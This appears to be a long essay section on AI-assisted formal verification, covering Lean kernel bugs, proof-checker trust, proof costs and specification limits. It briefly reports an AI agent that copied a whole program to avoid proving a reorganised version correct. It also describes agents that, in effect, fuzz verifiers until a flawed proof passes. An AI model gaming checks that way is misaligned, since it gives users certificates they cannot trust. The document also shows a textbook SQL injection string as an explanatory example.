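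If the AI also writes the program, the challenge has to leave the program's definition open. Comparator then checks the definition's name and type but can't verify that it is what the recipient intended. Suppose a challenge asks for a statement A and a proof that some conjecture is true exactly when A is. The expected answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can define A as the conjecture itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Lean's instructions therefore call for an additional check of such definitions, possibly by a person.

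Comparator also can't replay proofs that rely on compiled code, because an external checker has no access to Lean's compiler. SymCrypt's proofs use two compiled decision procedures, so a recipient would first have to replace those parts of the proofs to check them with Comparator.

### Kernel bugs found with AI

In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs that let its kernel accept false theorems. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). To exploit that bug, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where there were already easier ways to get a false theorem accepted. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so the first bug did not affect it.

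The second bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof had no gaps, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan, who had fuzzed lean-zip, reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug worked even against comparator.

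According to de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes, the bug came from how Lean's kernel handled unused type parameters. A Lean data type can have a parameter that its contents never mention. When the kernel processed certain nested types, it built a helper type that dropped such a parameter, so it never checked what the user had supplied for it. A meaningless expression there led to a contradiction. Lean's ordinary input checks would have caught the expression, but a program can bypass them by sending definitions directly to the kernel.

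The false proof also passed a version of nanoda that was about a week old. That version checked the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developer had fixed this bug a week before the report about Lean, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

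Acceptance by two checkers is very strong evidence against accidental errors. If each wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million, and their errors are independent, both accept about one in 10¹². This estimate assumes random faulty proofs, but an optimiser can search for one that both checkers accept, and it needs only one. A second checker still helps because an attack then takes two bugs instead of one, provided both checkers are up to date and separately designed. The lean4lean kernel had the same bug as the official one because its code for the types involved was ported from the original.

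Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, an article about the Collatz episode, mentions some in Isabelle, the system used for seL4's proofs.

Lean's developers have promised to invest in more independent checkers and more testing. A public test suite, the Lean Kernel Arena, already runs checkers on valid and faulty proofs. The Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* shows nanoda rejecting many small faulty examples within about two milliseconds each. An experimental variant rejected all 49 faulty proofs and accepted 100 of 102 valid ones, according to *Checker "sonanoda"*.

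### Trusting a solver or a kernel

Dafny, Verus and F* ask the recipient to trust more, namely Z3 and the translation from program to formulas.

| | Dafny, Verus and F* | Rocq and Lean |
|---|---|---|
| What accepts the proof | The translation and the SMT solver | The proof kernel |
| Possible second check | Another solver on the same formulas | Replay in an independent kernel |
| Unproved assumptions | `assume` statements, axioms, functions with unchecked bodies, settings that skip proofs | Axioms, which include unfinished proofs and trusted compiled code |
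| A documented failure | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the solver crashed | Lean's kernel and an old nanoda accepted the Collatz "disproof" |

Researchers who fuzz SMT solvers have found formulas for which Z3 gives a wrong answer. An AI agent that submits thousands of variations of a proof is in effect fuzzing the verifier, and it stops at the first variation that passes. A second solver could catch a bug in Z3 but not one in the translation into formulas, since both solvers would receive the same wrong formulas.

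The July bugs don't make kernels the worse choice. They got so much attention because a kernel is small enough that people expect it to be correct, and because anyone can run the faulty proof through another checker and compare the results.

### Fewer assumptions in Verus proofs

In Verus, the most likely problem is an unnoticed assumption. Antoneac and colleagues, whose work on a doubly linked list appeared in September 2026, wanted to find out how far Claude could reduce such assumptions. The list they verified stores its items in an array and refers to them by position, so Verus can't automatically determine how a change at one position affects the whole list.

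They first wrote a version by hand. It used nine `assume` statements, but these assumed that every item can still be reached after each change, which is much of what a user would want the proof to show. It also had three axiomatic lemmas, which are stated but not proved. A second version moved more of the assumptions from `assume` statements into such lemmas. A reviewer who counts only the `assume` statements would therefore underestimate how much is unproved.

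Claude's version covered all eight public operations and much stronger properties. Three sets of changes removed 64 of its original 75 `assume` statements:

- Claude added explicit statements that the chain of items has no loops, along with five lemmas. This removed 17.
- It saved facts about intermediate states under their own names, before later changes made Z3 lose them, and strengthened one routine's postconditions. This removed 44.
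- It supplied specific values to show that certain things exist, which removed 3.

Claude also split the main invariant in two, so that proofs about simple helper routines no longer had to cover the whole chain. The agent sometimes reasoned for a couple of hours, and a person had to point out what it had omitted. The team turned the lessons into reusable instructions for agents, and reports that an agent with these instructions can write strong specifications for such lists with few assumptions.

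### Replaying and reading large proofs

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gives an idea of how much computing a full check takes. According to Anthropic, it has about 13 million lines of Lean, and a clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. That is about 563 core-hours, which a recipient can rent. The team also ran comparator and a version of nanoda with small speed patches, and both accepted the proof.

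DeepMind's Signal proofs have about 6.5 million lines. At the same rate per line, the same machine would build them in just under three hours. This estimate is rough because some lines take far longer to check than others, and a single file of the liblzma proofs could take hours.

Reading is much slower. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 32,500 hours to read the Signal proofs, or about 18 years of full-time work. The 26,000 lines that people have to trust would take 130 hours, a little over three weeks. SymCrypt's 2,827 trusted lines would take about 14 hours. Definitions are dense, so a careful reviewer might manage only 50 lines an hour and need 520 hours for Signal's trusted lines. If the 1% that DeepMind's agents flagged for human review refers to the proofs, those 65,000 lines would take another 325 hours at 200 lines an hour.

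Proofs also need rechecking after a kernel bug is fixed, and the fix usually arrives in a new version of the proof assistant, which may not accept the old proof files. When the Fermat team moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair. Replaying an exported proof in an updated external checker should avoid most of that work.

### Can a proof that nobody reads earn trust?

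*Social processes and proofs of theorems and programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that program verification, however obtained, would never play the role that proofs play in mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it, simplify it and use it in their own work. Nobody does this with thousands of lines of tedious verification, so on this view nobody has good reason to believe the result. The paper adds that real programs keep changing, that their specifications are complicated, and that success in verifying small programs is little evidence that large ones can be verified.

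The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a good test of the main objection. According to its documentation, nobody has refereed it as mathematics. Yet the statement fits on one line, two kernels have checked every step, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. That is a strong reason to believe the theorem, though readers learn little from the proof about why it is true. A security certificate doesn't need to provide that kind of explanation, although engineers who later change the code may want one.

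The social process of checking proofs also continues. In the Collatz episode, one person published a suspicious proof, another reduced it to a few lines, Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report, and a colleague reviewed and improved the fix. That work benefits everyone who relies on Lean, whereas fixing a gap in a paper usually repairs only that paper and those that build on it.

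Doubts about whether large programs can be verified have also weakened, now that proofs cover 140,000 instructions of Signal's code. Code changes are less of an obstacle if agents can repair the proofs within hours, as they did for xv6, but people still have to review any change to the specification.

The point about complicated specifications has held up best. A checker cannot replace the 130 hours of reading for Signal, and a recipient who skips that reading is relying on DeepMind's reviewers. Outsiders need to read those 26,000 lines, argue about them and reuse them in other proofs, as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis saw happen in mathematics.

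## The cases compared: cost, coverage and assumptions

The projects described so far differ in size, cost and what they prove, as well as in the amount of text that people have to read.

| Project | Verified code | Proof | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 20 person-years |
| HACL* (2017) | 7,225 lines of C | 23,727 lines of F*, including the program | A person-week for a simple algorithm, several person-months for a hard one |
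| SymCrypt | 16,680 lines of Rust | 237,160 lines of Lean | About $50,000 at three dollars a line, plus expert time |
| Philipp's SPARK collection | 77,700 lines | 49,280 proof obligations | Six hours of supervision for one algorithm |
| lean-zip | – | – | About 660 Claude sessions in two months |
| 123 libraries (OSS-Verify) | 239 executables, typically 18,000 instructions each | 180 million lines of Rocq | A few weeks |
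| Signal | 140,000 instructions | 6.5 million lines of Lean | Five people for four weeks |

| Project | What the proof shows | Level | Main assumptions | Faults and gaps outside the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Functional correctness, later integrity and confidentiality | C, later mostly the Arm binary | Hardware, caches, boot code, DMA devices | Timing attacks such as Spectre |
| HACL* | Memory safety, functional correctness, secret independence | F* source | F*, Z3, KreMLin, usually a C compiler | Bugs in the accompanying C code |
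| SymCrypt | Functional correctness | Rust source | Rust compiler, Charon, Aeneas, instruction models | No theorem about timing leaks |
| SPARK collection | No run-time errors; correctness of some primitives | SPARK source | Compiler, GNATprove and its solvers | Lost secret bits in FrodoKEM, wrong field order in SSH |
| lean-zip | Decompression restores the original data | Lean source | Lean's compiler and runtime | Crash in the archive reader, overflow in the runtime |
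| 123 libraries | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | RISC-V binary | Harness, models of RISC-V and Linux | Calls that the harness never makes |
| Signal | Security of the protocol and its implementation | Arm binary | Cryptographic functions, key generation, genuine identity keys | Attacks through device linking |

### Proof-to-code ratios

seL4 has about 23 lines of proof for every line of C, and SymCrypt has about 14 lines of Lean for every line of Rust. The ratio for HACL* is only about 3, even though its F* files include the program itself, because Z3 worked out most of the small steps without anyone writing them down.

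Proofs about executables are much longer than proofs about source code. OSS-Verify's typical proof has 33 lines per machine instruction, and Signal's has 46. A line of source code usually becomes several instructions, so if the average is three, Signal's proof has about 140 lines for each line of source code. Much of the extra length probably comes from keeping track of registers and memory, which proofs about machine code have to do.

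But the level of the code doesn't fully explain the length of the proofs. The largest liblzma proof is about C source, yet it is 542 times as long as the function it covers, or 95 times as long as the function after macro expansion. Agents wrote that proof, and extra length takes an agent far less effort than it takes a person.

The ratio used to be a good measure of effort because a specialist had to write every line. Kleppmann calculates that seL4 took half a person-day per line of the kernel. Signal's five people worked for about 100 person-days in total, or 20 seconds per instruction. The Signal figure excludes the work of building AlphaProof Code, and the seL4 figure includes tools and libraries that others could reuse, which took nearly half the effort. Adjusting for either would still leave most of the difference between the two projects.

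The amount of text that people have to trust is a more useful figure for a proof that no person writes or reads. HACL* had 11 lines of specification for every 100 lines of C. SymCrypt has 17 lines of standards and instruction models for every 100 lines of Rust, and Signal has 19 lines of specifications and definitions for every 100 instructions. The proof-to-code ratio is about 14 times as high for Signal as for HACL*, but the ratio of trusted text to code is less than twice as high.

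### Effort and code size

Large programs might still be out of reach if effort grows faster than the code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on what funders should support, combines several small studies and concludes that proof effort grows with the square of code size. If a project of L lines took P person-years, one of n lines would take

$$P \cdot \left(\frac{n}{L}\right)^2.$$

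The essay uses seL4, rounded to 10,000 lines, as its reference. If effort grows with the square of code size, verifying Linux, which has about 40 million lines, would take 128 million person-years even if seL4 had needed only eight. The essay considers a three- to tenfold speed-up from AI most plausible over the next few years, and advises funders to choose existing programs well below 500,000 lines.

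Results from 2026 suggest that proof length grows more slowly than the square of code size. If growth were quadratic, the number of proof lines per instruction would rise in proportion to code size. Signal's verified code is 7.8 times as large as a typical OSS-Verify executable, so its proof would have about 260 lines per instruction. It has 46, even though it also covers a cryptographic protocol. This is only one comparison, between different proof assistants, but it looks much closer to linear growth.

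The work needed to verify a program probably depends as much on how tightly its parts are connected as on its size. Under the square law, a program that splits into ten independent parts of equal size takes a tenth as much work as a program of the same total size that doesn't split. Cryptographic algorithms and the 123 unrelated libraries separate well, but the parts of an operating system kernel don't. Much of the data behind the square law came from seL4, which is such a kernel.

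### Which vulnerability classes a proof can exclude

What a proof costs also depends on how much somebody has to write down before it can begin. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of security flaws that Claude has found in open-source software. On 2 November it listed 95 public records in the CVE catalogue, the standard register of known vulnerabilities. Here they are, grouped by what a specification would need in order to exclude them:

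| Kind of flaw | Records | What the specification needs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and integer errors | 68 | Almost nothing specific to the program |
| Endless loops and recursion | 2 | Almost nothing specific to the program |
| Faulty cryptography and certificate checks | 9 | A formal version of a published standard |
| Injection and path traversal | 8 | The grammar of the text that the program produces |
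| Broken access control and similar | 8 | A policy for this particular program |

Most of these projects are in C or C++, and Carlini and colleagues confirmed memory errors automatically, so the sample favours those errors. However, the resilience essay attributes a similar share, 70% of all security vulnerabilities, to memory-safety errors.

**Memory and integer errors.** The same rule against memory errors works for every program. Integer overflow is slightly harder to specify. A proof of memory safety covers overflows that lead to a write outside a buffer. But hash functions rely on numbers wrapping around, so a verifier can't forbid wrapping everywhere, and someone has to state which calculations must not wrap. In one recorded vulnerability in the cryptographic library wolfSSL, a 32-bit length counter wraps on messages over 4 GB, which lets an attacker forge authentication codes. A proof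 of memory safety wouldn't rule this out, because the program never accesses memory outside its bounds.

**Cryptography.** In another wolfSSL flaw, the final step of ChaCha20-Poly1305 decryption did not verify the authentication tag. The decryption routine discussed earlier had the same fault when its `if` line was removed, and adding two lines to the specification ruled the fault out. Timing leaks also have a general definition, but to apply it someone must mark which data are secret.

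**Injection.** Suppose a website looks up a user by placing the name that a visitor typed between quotation marks in a database query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'Alice'
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name gets every user, because the quotation mark ends the name early and the database treats the rest as part of the command. To exclude this, one needs a formal grammar for the query language. Let *parse* be the function that turns text into its grammatical structure, and *esc* the routine that makes the visitor's text x safe. The requirement is

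$$\text{parse}(\text{name = '}\,\text{esc}(x)\,\text{'}) = \text{Equals}(\text{name}, \text{Text}(x)) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

The requirement is that the database treats x as text to compare with names, whatever x contains. In standard SQL, two quotation marks in a row inside a text stand for one, so a routine that doubles every quotation mark meets this requirement. But MySQL, by default, also treats a quotation mark after a backslash as part of the text. If a visitor types `\' OR 1=1 -- `, the routine produces `\'' OR 1=1 -- `. MySQL reads the first mark as text and the second as the end of the name, then runs the rest as SQL. The proof is correct for standard SQL, but not for MySQL's default settings, because it assumes the wrong grammar.

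One such theorem doesn't cover a whole program either. In the health information system DHIS2, the attacker's text replaced a column name, which had no quotation marks around it. A certificate needs a similar theorem for every place where outside text enters a query.

**Access control.** The rule for the payment system from the start could be

$$\text{approve}(u, r) \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{manager}(u) \text{ and } u \ne \text{customer}(r),$$

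where u is a user and r a refund. The rule is as precise as a bounds check, and proving it need not be harder. The difficulty is that no language or standard supplies it, so somebody who knows the business must write it.

Such a rule can cover every operation, including ones whose risks nobody noticed. The chat server Rocket.Chat had a method that let people delete files without logging in. If its developers had tried to prove that only an authorised user can delete a file through any method, the proof would have failed on that method. Bug hunters, however, don't need a written policy. Anthropic compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. Such bugs may therefore become easy to find before anyone has written the rules needed to exclude them.

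Proofs about concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time, need a richer model of the machine. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several threads share. Before anyone can prove it correct, people have to decide, among other things, whether items must leave in the order they arrived, which operations are indivisible and whether memory can run out.

A proof that assumes memory operations happen one at a time can be valid while the program fails. Suppose x and y are both 0. One thread sets x to 1 and then reads y, while another sets y to 1 and then reads x. If the four steps happen one after another, whichever read comes last follows both writes and must return 1. On ordinary x86 and Arm processors, however, both threads can read 0, because a core may carry out its read before its own write is visible to the other core.

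The proofs for seL4, SymCrypt and the 123 libraries all leave out concurrent code. According to the resilience essay, the multi-core version of seL4 remains unverified because researchers lack frameworks even for reasoning properly about the properties they would want from concurrent systems. The claim about frameworks is too strong, because the Rocq library Iris exists for such reasoning, and an agent has proved its core lemmas.

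**Attacks that bypass the code.** A program can't distinguish an attacker with a stolen password from the password's owner, so even a correct access-control routine lets the attacker in. A compromised build system, like the one behind the liblzma backdoor, can replace a proved program with another. A theorem about the exact bytes of an executable gives some protection, because it doesn't apply to the altered file. But a program with a backdoor need not crash, so an attacker could supply a valid no-crash proof for the altered version. Excluding the backdoor would require checking the delivered file against a specification of what the program must do.

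### When the code changes

A proof about an executable no longer applies once recompilation changes the file, even if the programmer only corrected a spelling mistake in an error message. A proof about source code often still holds after small changes elsewhere in the program.

The amount of human work depends mainly on whether the specification changes. If a programmer makes a routine faster without changing what it does, an agent can look for a new proof of the same theorem, and nobody has to approve anything new. If the routine does something new, people have to review a new specification before a proof of it is useful.

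There is reasonable evidence that agents can repair broken proofs. They restored the xv6 proofs within several hours of each change and moved the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to a new version of Lean. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Spiwack wrote the specifications in Rocq, and an agent wrote nearly all the code and every proof. When the program changed, the agent worked through the affected proofs and often noticed that a lemma was missing in another file. Spiwack, who has a doctorate in the field, considers this help one of the greatest reliefs agents offer, because people find such repairs slow and painful.

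In the same experiment, the agent once copied the entire program to avoid proving a reorganised version correct. One proof file grew past 7,000 lines, and Spiwack no longer understood it. When a proof took a long time, Spiwack couldn't tell whether the agent was lost or the proof was badly organised, and so couldn't help. The work typically used up a week's AI allowance in under two days, and Spiwack guesses that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the program.

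None of these examples covers an actively developed production library over several years, where the speed of proof repair will matter a great deal. If a project releases a version every two weeks and each new proof takes four weeks, as DeepMind's first proof for Signal did, every proof will be out of date before it is finished.

### The pace of AI bug finding

Security patches are among the changes that invalidate certificates, and AI is finding possible vulnerabilities very quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 in open-source projects. By 2 November, the total on Anthropic's dashboard was 37,966 for all Claude models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these candidates as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has examined it, so the totals include false alarms.

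Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. This rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic sends the most severe candidates for review first. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, including 3,225 without outside review. Developers had patched 629, or about one in eight.

Patches lag behind reports, so this share should rise, but people limit the pace of both. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report, and developers, many of them volunteers, then have to write and release the patches.

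Proofs don't remove that bottleneck right away, because trying to prove a program safe also uncovers bugs. The libexpat overflow that OSS-Verify found appears on the same dashboard as the others. The advantage comes once a finished proof shows that the code it covers has no more bugs of that class. So far, bug finding has reached many more projects. Anthropic has reported flaws in 680, while OSS-Verify has proofs for 123 libraries, and those proofs cover only the calls that its harnesses make.

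### How far verification might spread

Kleppmann's 2025 prediction that verification will become mainstream is based mostly on cost. He argues that skipping proofs has made economic sense for most systems because bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. If AI makes proofs cheap, many more systems will be worth verifying, and the remaining obstacle will be the cultural belief that formal methods are impractical.

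A year later, the first half of this prediction looks right. CryptoProver verified a ChaCha20 implementation for $4.14 once people had written the specification. But most of the projects in the tables come from AI companies, large software companies or verification researchers, and there is little sign yet that ordinary development teams write proofs. Kleppmann notes that lower costs might not be enough, because users often bear the losses when software fails, while developers would have to pay for the proof.

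*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal methods company Galois, argues from security instead of cost. Mozilla had used Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this alarming because attackers can use the same models and need only one bug that the defenders missed. If a program has 1,000 exploitable bugs and its developers find 95% of them, 50 remain, whereas a proof would rule out every bug in the class it covers.

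The argument is strong for small components that protect the rest of a system, such as memory isolation and access control, two of the examples Galois gives. In the helicopter trial, the attackers did not breach seL4 even when they controlled the camera software. But Galois goes too far in calling a proof of correctness "the last patch you need". lean-zip needed a patch to its runtime, and developers will have to keep patching the unverified parts of any large program.

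Tolmach and Klaus expect specifications and models to be the main limit. They also cite a success for AI-driven formalisation, in which the head of Claude Code had an AI formalise one of Anthropic's own software packages and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. An imperfect formal model can still help find bugs, but a certificate needs an accurate one. In a benchmark they cite, AI systems wrote formal models of real software. Nearly all of these were grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the code.

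Spiwack is more sceptical about writing specifications and leaving the programming to agents. The main invariant of the SAT solver took about 50 lines, and Spiwack left parts of it out at first, so the agent spent a long time on proofs that could not succeed. The specification also didn't require efficient code, so somebody still had to read the program. Spiwack would probably have finished sooner by writing the solver by hand without proofs, but not if the proofs had to be written by hand too.

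Difficulties with adoption have also held back existing verified software. The resilience essay gives the example of miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS that researchers developed over ten years. Few people use it, partly because its functions differ from OpenSSL's, so applications would need rewriting. CompCert can produce slower programs than ordinary compilers, and Firefox's developers had concerns about the style of HACL*'s generated code. Operators of critical infrastructure hesitate to install even urgent patches, let alone replace a library.

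The newer projects avoid several of these problems because they prove properties of code that people already use. Nobody has to learn a new library to benefit from the Signal proofs. As Leip notes, proofs about executables can also cover programs from many source languages. This might help with old systems in COBOL, which is still common in banks and government but has so many incompatible dialects that a formal definition from the 1990s covered only about 40% of it. Nobody has yet published a proof about a COBOL program's executable, and doing so would still require finding out what the program is supposed to do.

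Everyone who uses a free library gains from a proof about it, but no single user has much reason to fund one. Anthropic and Theorem paid for proofs about 123 libraries as a research project. Someone would have to pay again to keep those proofs current whenever a library changes.
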